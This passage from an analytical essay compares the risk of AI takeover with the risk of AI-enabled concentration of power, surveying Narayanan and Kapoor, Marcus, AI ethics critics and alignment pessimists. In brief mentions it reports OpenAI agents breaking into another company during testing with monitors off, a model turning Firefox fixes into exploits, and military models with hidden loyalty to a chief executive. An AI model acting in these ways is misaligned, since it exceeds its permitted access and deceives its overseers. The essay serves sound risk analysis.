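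An alignment optimist can discount the part of this worry that concerns misaligned AI, but obedient AI would also design weapons for an owner who wanted them. If attack really is that much easier than defence, she again faces Barak's tension between control and distribution, and can't rely on wide access to keep k low.

An experiment by Epoch in October 2026 shows how open-weight models can help attackers. Its researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into attacks that worked with a single click, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is one of the leading advocates of open models.

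These attacks depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. If Mozilla shortens that delay, the attacks become less useful, and every Firefox user benefits without needing their own AI. In this case, defences can spread as widely as attacks, and AI can help to write them. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because nobody can protect a billion people from a new virus overnight.

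That difference affects how much central control the argument justifies. Governments could restrict the few abilities that defenders can't counter and leave everything else widely available, including the help with law, accounting and investigation that keeps rulers in check. A court can audit the police without a model that can design viruses, for example. This approach might fail if general intelligence is enough to design such weapons, because there would be no separate ability to remove. Someone would then have to control the strongest models themselves, and k would depend on whether whoever controlled them answered to a legislature or only to a president.

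### What would raise or lower k

Evidence about the race between companies should mainly change estimates of what company leaders could do. The danger from them would be greater if the open-weight lag grew from four months to more than a year, or stayed at four months while AI improved several times as fast. It would also be greater if companies kept their best models to themselves for longer, if one developer used a third of the world's AI computing power instead of a tenth, or if two of the five merged. If the lag stays short, chips become cheaper, and companies keep releasing models soon after training them, k should fall.

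This has little bearing on heads of government. For them, it matters more who has to approve an order before a military or police AI carries it out. An automated army that takes orders from the president alone should raise k a good deal, even if it buys from ten suppliers. So should a contract that gives the executive a more capable model than the legislature and courts can get. A legal requirement for approval by someone the president can't dismiss should lower k, as long as the AI enforces it. An opposition party or auditor with enough computing power to examine what a ministry's AI has been doing should also lower it.

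An actual confrontation would be more informative than any of these. If a leader with a largely automated state gave it an unlawful order and a court stopped him, that would be some direct evidence for trusting institutions. So far, institutions have survived constitutional crises only while the state was staffed by people who could refuse orders.

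## Dismissing both risks because AI will not become powerful enough

Someone who doubts that AI will become capable enough can dismiss both risks. AI would have to outmatch armies, companies and governments to take over. It could keep a few people in lasting control only by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and employees who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. A sceptic can argue that people will go on staffing the state because AI won't be good enough to replace them.

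A sceptic can coherently dismiss both risks without believing that alignment is easy. She may think AI companies are hopeless at making their models behave, but give a low value to P(C), the chance in the earlier arithmetic that AI becomes capable enough to decide who rules. A low P(C) doesn't change which risk is larger, but it limits their total. If P(C) is 1%, the combined risk of takeover and concentrated power can't exceed 1%, whatever she thinks about alignment or how leaders would use AI. Whether she is right to dismiss both risks then depends on whether her forecast is right, and for how long.

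### Why AI might spread slowly

The most detailed case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean like electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and getting those products adopted, and argue that a jump in methods doesn't produce a jump in adoption.

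When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The gains came after they rebuilt their factories around the production line, with new buildings, training and ways of managing people. That took about 40 years. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used it but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

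Adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis.

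Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability turns into power by itself. They argue that somebody has to give an AI system its passwords, money and authority, and that organisations will do so only after it has worked reliably on less important jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, they expect its owner to switch it off well before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They would control AI with methods used in other engineering, such as limits on access, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They put little trust in alignment, because a model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud.

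Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They also expect bad behaviour to come to light during testing. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is awkward for this view, because the agents misbehaved during testing but had already attacked another company by the time their behaviour came to light.

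### A slow technology can still serve a few

Narayanan and Kapoor take concentrated power seriously, listing it as a systemic risk along with mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule. They say these systemic risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They think the systemic risks are unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious. The danger they describe comes from companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests as AI amplifies existing problems, and it doesn't require a coup.

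They therefore favour resilience, the ability of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. This includes protecting the free press, whistleblowers and labour markets, setting up early warning systems, and getting AI to the people who defend hospitals and power grids. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few approved organisations, because these would increase market concentration, and a flaw in one dominant model would expose everybody who relied on it.

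They acknowledge that open models, competition and a variety of regulators would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

The essay offers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and refuse to attach probabilities, because they think nobody has a sound basis for them. Someone could agree that slow change is most likely and still give a 20% chance to much faster change. Combined with the earlier optimist's other figures, that would put the risk of concentrated power at about 2%. Second, the essay explicitly excludes military AI, which is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but the military is the institution that matters most in a coup.

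### What they added in 2026

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replied in May 2026 to criticism from the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted the economic views behind it but not the views on safety. The reply says that the argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. It says the risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

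A president who plans to stay in office illegally is more like the attacker than the factory owner. He needs a few agencies to change quickly, not the whole economy, and he may be able to waive the safety rules that slow down a hospital. He would still face some delay. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, a 2026 podcast, set out the argument that moving a model from a company's servers into use in an army or a ministry involves significant friction. This friction protects better against a sudden seizure of power than against one that a government prepares over several years.

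Narayanan and Kapoor spend most of the May essay warning about state power. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Nuclear controls were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they think restrictions can gain a few months at most unless governments go on to control open models and perhaps even the movement of researchers. The next powerful technology would then prompt the same demands.

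They cite encryption as a precedent. The American government restricted its export, proposed guaranteed access to private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is a fair warning about governments, though encryption is mainly defensive and AI is also useful for attack.

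The two also run a newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, named after their original essay. Its post *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) is the text of a keynote Narayanan gave at a machine learning conference in July. He told the audience "We're not AI skeptics", and said their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI that improves itself. Self-improvement doesn't worry him much. He thinks it could make models faster and more efficient, which is easy to measure, but wouldn't automatically make them creative or speed up a clinical trial that needs thousands of patients and ten years or more.

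His team had also measured reliability separately from capability. An agent that scores 70% on a test might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. The first agent is useful for the tasks it can do, but the second would complete ten tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. His team found that over roughly two years, the capability of models from three leading companies rose sharply while their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

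### Crane operators and coups

Narayanan expects people to work with AI much as a crane operator works with a crane, with the machine doing the heavy lifting and the person staying in control. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says AI will do any task that somebody can specify precisely, and people will do the parts that nobody can specify that way.

This makes an AI takeover less likely, but it is much less reassuring about a president who wants to cancel an election. If one operator with AI can do the work of a hundred clerks, a ministry that used to need 10,000 willing clerks needs only 100 willing operators, and 100 loyal people are far easier to find than 10,000. The orders that would cancel an election are also quite precise. Total employment may well grow, as Narayanan expects, while fewer people can obstruct a particular order.

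Narayanan does see a related danger in AI owning companies and hiring and firing staff. Some people hope alignment will make such a future safe, but he says it would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government.

### Marcus's doubts about the technology itself

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that large language models are a poor route to general intelligence. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026), he says he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over or will any time soon. He presumes they will eventually become superintelligent, though they aren't yet, but he has never seen a pessimist explain convincingly how superintelligent machines would kill everyone. That last point doesn't address the worry that AI could control humanity without exterminating it.

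Marcus does worry about who controls AI companies. He thinks a decade of warnings about extinction has attracted investors to OpenAI and Anthropic and helped create a concentration of power that is itself highly dangerous. He has also argued that the companies can't be left to regulate themselves, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (mid-November 2026), he makes the economic case. He argues that models remain unreliable and poor at following instructions, and that companies struggle to profit because they all use similar techniques and undercut one another's prices. Nvidia's shares had fallen by 29% in six months. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

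These two arguments are in tension. In September Marcus wrote that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic might prove "one of the worst things humanity has ever done". Two months later he doubted whether they could support themselves. The claims are compatible, because a company can do a lot of political damage while losing money. But if the bubble is bursting, the power he fears should be shrinking too, unless richer companies buy the weaker ones.

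### Weak as a danger, strong as an investment

To be consistent, anyone who dismisses both risks because they doubt AI will become powerful enough has to apply the same forecast to AI's benefits and to national advantage. Marcus clearly does, since he thinks investors have wildly overestimated the returns.

Narayanan passes it too, since he expects the benefits to take decades for the same reasons he expects the disruption to. In his keynote he rejected the idea that the first country to reach a capability milestone will get the economic rewards, because those depend on how well a country uses AI. In *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, an interview on the podcast Capitalisn't, he called talk of a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence "deeply misguided". He also said that a merging of government and big technology companies in a race with China was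 something to worry about.

Many people could fail the test. A politician might dismiss the risk of coups by calling AI a glorified autocomplete, then demand subsidies because whichever country leads in AI will dominate the century. Someone who expects AI to have modest effects can consistently want their country to lead. If AI raised annual growth by one percentage point, a country would be about 22% richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been, but nobody could replace an army with that AI. The claim that the lead will be decisive is harder to reconcile with dismissing coups, because AI that could decide a contest between China and the United States could probably decide one between a president and a parliament.

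### What weak AI can do for a ruler

Surveillance, censorship and automated administration need far less capable AI than a takeover does. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who compiled about 50 ways organisations use statistical predictions, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child, to make decisions about individuals. Most of these systems use simple techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI spreads slowly, but it also shows that organisations can automate decisions about people's lives without anything like a modern model.

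Unreliability is also a weaker safeguard here. A hospital will drop a tool that floods its doctors with false alarms. But suppose a government wants to find 10,000 opposition organisers among ten million citizens, and has a program that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 6,000 organisers and about 100,000 people who were not. No honest court would accept that, but a government that only wants to keep its opponents out of public jobs might, since the mistakes don't harm it and the fear they cause may be useful to it.

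Such tools can help a regime last even though they don't provide an army, so the two dangers need different values for P(C). Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 2% chance of ever being able to take over and a 50% chance of becoming good enough to keep a ruling group in place. She is also pessimistic about alignment and gives it only a 20% chance, with the other figures as before. Her takeover risk is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8%, and her concentration risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. With a single P(C), she would have had to rank takeover first. Weak AI is probably also easier to control than strong AI, which would widen the gap.

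So she ranks her concerns in roughly the same order as Narayanan and Kapoor, who reach that order without using numbers. Narayanan, Kapoor and Marcus all doubt AI's capabilities, but none of them uses that doubt to dismiss concerns about surveillance or corporate power. The people who make that mistake hear that AI is overhyped and conclude that nobody could do much harm with it.

### What AI did in 2026

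*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, recounts that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, in September. According to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most prestigious open problem in mathematics.

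In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that the night before the proof, somebody at dinner asked him whether it would take several more years. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step, and the Lean community has verified it. In comments quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that just a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

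De Toffoli and Duede, who are both philosophers and mathematicians, object that a proof should give people understanding and that AI-generated proofs don't. That may be a serious loss to mathematics, but a general whose AI has found a way into a rival's network can use it without understanding how it works.

Marcus raises a more important objection in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the models for months, and that general intelligence would not have needed him. This is some reason to doubt that an AI takeover is imminent, but it does not lessen the worry about concentrated power, because in that scenario a person is directing the AI.

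Yudkowsky argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including improving AI itself. Narayanan also thinks AI does best where success is easy to check, but they disagree about how much of what matters can be checked. There are clear tests for breaking into a computer, recognising a face and hitting a target, but not for judging whether the generals will stay loyal. AI might therefore give someone plotting a coup excellent technical help but ordinary political advice.

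The break-in by OpenAI's agents and the cheap attacks on Firefox make the sceptic's position on security hard to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in May that older automated tools were already far better than people at finding software flaws, and that defenders had learned to use them. They granted that the change from those tools to AI might not be smooth.

Research gives them more support. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a very small sample, and the papers' authors, who judged the results, may have favoured their own approach. Still, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet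 do open-ended AI research* makes the fair point that most other tests cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

Narayanan's forecasts about creativity look worse. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human invention, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems. Within four months, the exceptions included the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

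### What happened in the wider economy

The economic record fits slow adoption much better. As of May 2026, American growth had been about average and unemployment was below 5%. Narayanan told his July audience that the number of radiologists had grown since a famous 2016 prediction that AI would soon make them nearly extinct. He also said the number of translators was roughly stable, although the 2025 essay had listed them among the few occupations with substantial job losses. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

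A large gain in AI capability can have a modest effect, as software engineering shows. Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build and then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job still takes 70% as long as before, and even instant coding would leave two thirds of the work. This calculation is no longer reassuring once AI can do the other two thirds as well. One of his own team's tests covered part of that work by having an agent build an app and upload it to Apple's store.

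Average growth in 2026 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy suddenly in 2029 would still expect average growth in 2026. The blogger oliviahelens similarly objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects don't show AI to be continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cautioned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who adopted their view because a model disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an astonishing proof doesn't refute a theory about how slowly organisations change.

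### Which forecasts still hold

After 2026, it is not reasonable to dismiss either danger by claiming that AI can't do difficult intellectual work. A sceptic can still argue that the best results depended on a skilled person, and that agents are too unreliable to run important institutions unsupervised. If both claims are true, they reduce the near-term risk of an AI takeover more than the risk from a ruler who uses AI, because the ruler can direct it himself and may tolerate its errors.

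The most defensible forecast is that replacing people throughout the economy will take decades. If it is right, Rose Hadshar's slow route to oligarchy through wealth will not be possible for a long time. The forecast applies much less to armies and police forces, because a government could automate those first. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise.

None of these sceptics says that AI will never be powerful enough. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will follow the world they describe. Their views support a low P(C) for the next ten or twenty years, but the two extreme dangers could still come later. The delay is valuable if legislators use it. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that people on both sides of the debate about AI's future supported transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that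 the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these measures.

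## AI ethics critics who reject misalignment fears but oppose corporate power

Narayanan, Kapoor and Marcus doubt that AI will take over soon, and also worry about the companies that build it. Some critics from AI ethics, a field that studies the harm automated systems do to people now, hold both views more fiercely. They think AI takeover is a fantasy that makes AI companies stronger.

Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the AI Now Institute all fear concentrated power far more than AI takeover. One would expect the same of people who thought alignment was easy and therefore worried about concentrated power. Gebru, a computer vision researcher whom Google dismissed in 2020, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Hanna, a sociologist, directs research there and presents a podcast with Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Whittaker is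 president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The AI Now Institute is a research group that studies the power of technology companies.

### How a few companies stay in charge

*Artificial Power*, an AI Now report by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), traces the problem to about 2012, when researchers found that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The big technology companies had plenty of both, so they hired the researchers, and building bigger models became the field's main route to progress. The report treats this as a choice that suited the companies and that the field could have made differently.

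Meredith Whittaker objects to how AI companies got their data. In a TIME profile, she complains that a handful of companies have taken billions of hours of other people's work and "launder that as 'intelligence'".

A start-up that wants to train a large model usually has to rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. OpenAI rented Microsoft's computers at a steep discount. In return, by mid-2025, Microsoft had a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue and access to its technology. Brennan and colleagues argue that cheaper models don't weaken the companies that own the computers much. If computing power is scarce, the owners can charge a lot for it, and if models need less of it, people use them more and the owners rent out just as much. The same companies also control the ways to reach customers. When the American government asked a court to make Google sell its web browser, Chrome, OpenAI offered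 to buy it.

The public helps pay for data centres. Indiana exempts them from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years. A local utility estimates that a 1,000-megawatt centre would spend about $493 million a year on power. Residents pay 7% tax on their electricity, so exempting a centre of that size would cost the state about $34 million a year. AI companies have also used the race with China to argue against data protection and competition laws.

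Exaggerated claims about a product can shut out competitors before it has proved itself. In the AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, a February 2026 interview, Gebru says that after Meta announced a single model covering 200 languages, some potential investors told small companies building translation tools for African languages to close, because Facebook had "solved it". She says people at OpenAI told such companies that OpenAI would soon put them out of business, and that they would do better to sell it their data, for which it would pay very little.

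Whittaker doesn't think open models fix this. In the AI Now Institute's *Open Source*, from the same month, she grants that being able to inspect a model or run it privately is useful. But whoever downloads one still needs data, labour, computers and a way to reach users, and the big companies have more of all four. Yann LeCun's hopes for a shared open model depend on overcoming these advantages.

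### Power from technology that doesn't work

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call artificial intelligence a con and "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation. This view is consistent with fearing the people who own the technology, because a bad tool can give its owner power if the people it is used on can't refuse it. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested and jailed Robert Williams because a face-matching program had confused him with a thief.

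In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job*, Bender and Hanna say that AI won't take people's jobs but will make them a lot worse. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly because a studio could save money by having a chatbot produce a script, even a poor one, and then paying a writer the lower rate for rewriting it. Bender and Hanna also expect governments to use chatbots to provide public services to the poor, while the powerful go on seeing human doctors.

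The AI Now report also warns of a financial bubble, but argues that the biggest companies are still worth fearing because they have arranged to lose less than everyone else if it bursts. They can let leases on some data centres lapse and use some of the others for ordinary computing, while electricity companies and their customers pay for unneeded power stations. However, the report admits that the newest AI data centres are hard to use for anything else, which weakens its argument.

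### How this differs from a coup

The critics and the researchers who study AI-enabled coups both talk about concentrated power, but they have very different events in mind.

| | Corporate power as the critics describe it | A power grab with superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or decades | Perhaps days, after longer preparation |
| Severity | Worse jobs and services, more surveillance, weaker democracy | Most people lose any say in how they are governed |
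| Reversibility | Courts, unions and voters can still undo much of it | Perhaps permanent, if rulers no longer need people's cooperation |
| AI required | What companies already sell, even if it works badly | AI that can replace soldiers and officials |

The critics would object that the middle column can quickly get a lot worse. Brennan and colleagues call the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, a "power grab" and accuse it of breaking up the federal government and raiding citizens' data. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) asked their podcast guest, a technology policy researcher, to name the most important issues facing humanity. Maréchal answered that the technology industry was taking over the American government and dismantling liberal democracy.

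Even if she is right, that government still employs people who can refuse orders, and a superhuman AI workforce would remove that safeguard. But the slower process could prepare the way for a coup, because a president would find it easier to take over a state whose ministries had already handed their records and daily decisions to three cloud companies.

### The same ranking for a different reason

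The AI ethics critics reject the premises about capability and obedience in the argument from easy alignment. They accept versions of its other two premises, that few people will control AI and that those people will use it to gain power.

Bender says in the podcast that artificial superintelligence is "never gonna happen". The AI Now report is a little more cautious, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

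The critics don't think alignment is easy, either. Gebru says that general-purpose models are "never going to be safe", because nobody has defined what they are for. A speech recogniser has a clear task, so an engineer can check its transcript against the recording. ChatGPT, by contrast, accepts any input and can produce any output. She points to Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates, which doctors use for patient notes. By her account, when someone said a man was wearing a necklace, Whisper wrote that he was holding a "terror knife" and had killed people. An alignment pessimist could agree with nearly all of this and add that such systems will one day be powerful.

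In the earlier arithmetic, a critic who gives AI no chance of becoming able to decide who rules gets zero for both AI takeover and concentrated power. Her fear of corporate power needs a separate estimate, the chance that companies gain lasting control with AI much like today's. Suppose she puts it at 20%. If she then lowers her estimate of the chance of alignment from 98% to 20%, concentrated power stays at 20% and takeover at zero, so her ranking doesn't change. The same revision would reverse the ranking of the optimist in the earlier example.

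The critics' position is consistent, but it isn't evidence that confidence in alignment leads people to worry about power. Grouping people only by what they fear would put Bender with Quintin Pope, who thinks AI will be powerful and easy to control, even though the two would disagree about almost everything else.

AI Now accepts one important part of the argument. It says that if AGI were ever achieved, power would be "further concentrated" in the hands of the companies that already control the data, the computers and the routes to market. This amounts to saying that k, the chance that capable and obedient AI leads to lasting rule by a few, is substantial. But this is one clause in a long report, and AI Now doesn't discuss what anyone should do in that case.

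### The case that takeover talk is a distraction

The critics also say that it does harm to discuss AI takeover, for several reasons that don't stand or fall together.

One objection is that a danger to everybody draws attention away from smaller dangers. Bender and Hanna call "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, a ruse that distracts people from daily harms. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch similarly argues that a scenario of human extinction or subjugation "dwarfs the significance of all other problems" for anyone who accepts it. Whittaker makes a class-based objection in an interview excerpted by Belshaw in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, saying that such arguments imply waiting until the most privileged people are threatened before a risk counts as big enough.

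The evidence that fears of misalignment crowd out other concerns is mixed. Hanna's main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made the largest AI companies document and review their most advanced models. She says it prevented work on discrimination, labour protection and copyright, and the governor vetoed it anyway. Bender also complains that one of the nine forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023 was devoted entirely to catastrophic risks, but that left eight for other topics.

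Bernie Sanders, the podcast's subject, fits this claim poorly, because fear of extinction evidently didn't make him forget who owned the AI companies. He had just hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, and Hanna and Maréchal were dismayed that a lifelong ally of workers had fallen for the idea. But a few weeks earlier he had held a press conference with union leaders that Maréchal thought was excellent, and in June he proposed giving the public a half stake in every big AI company.

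These critics also complain that warnings about extinction work as advertising. A company that says its product might destroy the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and Brennan and colleagues argue that people who fear extinction have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up. They add that such fears encourage an arms race, because a government that believes AI is that dangerous will want to have it before China does. This is plausible, and Dario Amodei's case for building AI first is an example. But a warning that helps sell a product may still be true, just as a missile may be able to flatten a city even though its maker says so to sell it.

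SB 1047 counts against the advertising theory too. If fear of AI takeover mainly served the companies, they should have welcomed a bill that grew out of that fear. AI Now recounts that much of the industry fought the bill as hard as it could, and that within fifteen months Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. AI Now takes this as proof that the companies' concern was insincere, and that may well be right. The industry's opposition also suggests that sincerely concerned people had proposed something the companies didn't want.

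The complaint about responsibility is better. Maréchal observes that when people discuss nuclear weapons, nobody talks as if the bombs made the decisions. She says that people discussing rogue AI attribute all the agency to an imaginary being and excuse those who build, sell and profit from AI. Hanna adds that somebody has to connect an AI system to anything important before it can do damage there. When OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI itself had set up the tests and left its monitors switched off. Still, the company's responsibility doesn't settle whether such agents are dangerous, and engineers who want to prevent another attack need to know why the agents did it.

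### If very capable AI arrives anyway

The obvious objection is that the critics may be wrong about AI's capabilities, which would leave them unprepared for the worst form of the corporate power they fear. At Sanders's panel, the AI researcher David Krueger said that throughout his twelve years in the field, people had kept naming things AI would never do, and that AI had done half of them within a year. Bender and Hanna replied that test scores are poor evidence because companies design many of the tests themselves and the answers may have been in the models' training data.

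That was a fair reply about tests, but it can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis six months later, because there was no existing answer for the AI to have seen. Hanna also dismissed Krueger's claim that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code, but Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. None of this shows that superintelligence is near, but the claim that it will never arrive has become very hard to defend.

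The mistake would matter because very capable AI would make some of the critics' best remedies ineffective. Brennan and colleagues call worker organising the clearest way to protect institutions from being captured through AI. Suppose the staff of an electoral office win a contract under which AI may draft official notices but only a person may send them. A president who wants to cancel the election then needs their help, which they can refuse. If AI can run the whole office, he can break the contract, dismiss the staff and ignore any strike. The contract would need the backing of a law that someone could enforce against him.

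Gebru's alternative to the giant companies has a similar limit. She wants small organisations to build tools for particular tasks and pool their resources. DAIR is buying its own computers for about $400,000, before electricity and staff, while renting the equivalent would cost almost $2 million a year. This approach is sensible for making a good Ghanaian translation tool. But Alex Chalmers argues in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* that groups such as AI Now and DAIR have no answer to the concentration of the most advanced AI. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Chalmers says community-run alternatives "will never match their capabilities". He would rather have professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern how AI is used in their own fields, so that the companies have to satisfy many different groups, though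 he concedes that this wouldn't end the concentration either.

Gebru could answer that she isn't trying to match the companies, since she thinks building a giant general-purpose model is a bad idea whatever it costs. This answer works as long as the giant models don't work well. If a government had an AI that could break into every phone in the country, a specialised tool such as a translator would be no defence against it.

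More generally, the critics answer that planning for superhuman AI strengthens the companies that promise it. They have a point about publicity, since holding a hearing on superintelligence implies that the industry's forecast deserves attention. But people can prepare for something without advertising it, and some scenarios make poor advertisements. A chief executive who wants to sell software to the army gains little from a report on how he could make that software secretly loyal to himself.

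### Shared measures and separate ones

People who disagree about superintelligence can still want the same rules. AI Now calls for a "zero trust" policy, with firm limits on the most harmful uses and an end to companies assessing their own systems. Addressing Tom Davidson's fear of hidden loyalties would also require outsiders to examine what companies build. But the two concerns call for different tests, because checking whether a hiring tool discriminates against women won't reveal whether a military model secretly obeys the chief executive.

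Whittaker's campaign for private messaging is useful whether or not AI becomes superhuman. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, from June 2026, explains her objection to AI agents. To buy a family's Christmas presents, an agent might need the user's credit card, browser, calendar and Signal messages. It would read the messages on the phone, where they aren't encrypted, so Signal's encryption in transit wouldn't protect them. Nolan's *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (2025) reports that she has used that phrase for the problem. She is worried about hackers, companies and governments using today's technology. But an opposition trying to stop a president from staging a coup with superhuman AI would also need to talk without the president listening.

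The two sides disagree about military AI. Davidson expects armies to automate and wants their AI systems to be loyal to the law. The critics think this concedes too much, because it accepts the companies' claims about what AI will be able to do and leaves them with the military contracts. They would rather keep AI out of military jobs. If governments followed this advice, the coup researchers would have much less to fear, but any that automate their armies anyway will need someone to decide whose orders the systems obey.

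Maréchal rejects an alliance with people who fear AI takeover. Colleagues in Washington tell her that the same policies would address both sets of concerns, and she replies that this can't be true because one set is made up. Hanna agrees with her. It is reasonable to insist on honesty here, since a rule against biased hiring software won't stop a rogue AI, but their objection is a less convincing reason to turn down support. A ban on police use of face recognition would have spared Robert Williams a night in jail and would make a future dictator's work harder, whatever its supporters believed about superintelligence. An alliance would be harder to maintain if a legislature had time for only one bill and had to choose between addressing discrimination by the software employers use now and hidden loyalties in a future army.

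## Alignment pessimists who put the question of control second

Some of the people Maréchal refuses to work with think her side is fighting over the wrong thing. These pessimists expect that nobody will be able to make superintelligent AI do what they want. If they're right, whoever builds it first won't rule anybody, and it makes little difference whether the builder is OpenAI, the Pentagon or the Chinese Communist Party. Alignment optimists have reason to ask who will control AI because they expect somebody to.

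Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), express this view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The builder's motives don't affect the argument, because any builder who used the same methods would have the same problem. As Rendall and colleagues explain, training rewards an AI for doing what its trainers want, but why the AI does it is largely unknown. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards.

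Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument about power in his paper "Control Inversion", which the newsletter Import AI (2025) covered. A tool gives power to whoever holds it, but Aguirre argues that AI will do this less as it becomes more intelligent and autonomous, and will "more and more absorb power" instead. He concludes that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the winner ends up in conflict with something faster and more strategic than any human.

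Anyone this doubtful about alignment can rank takeover first without contradiction, as the earlier arithmetic showed for a pessimist who gave alignment a 20% chance. Some pessimists go further and argue that even a determined would-be dictator could almost never get a superintelligence to serve him.

### The trouble with serving one man

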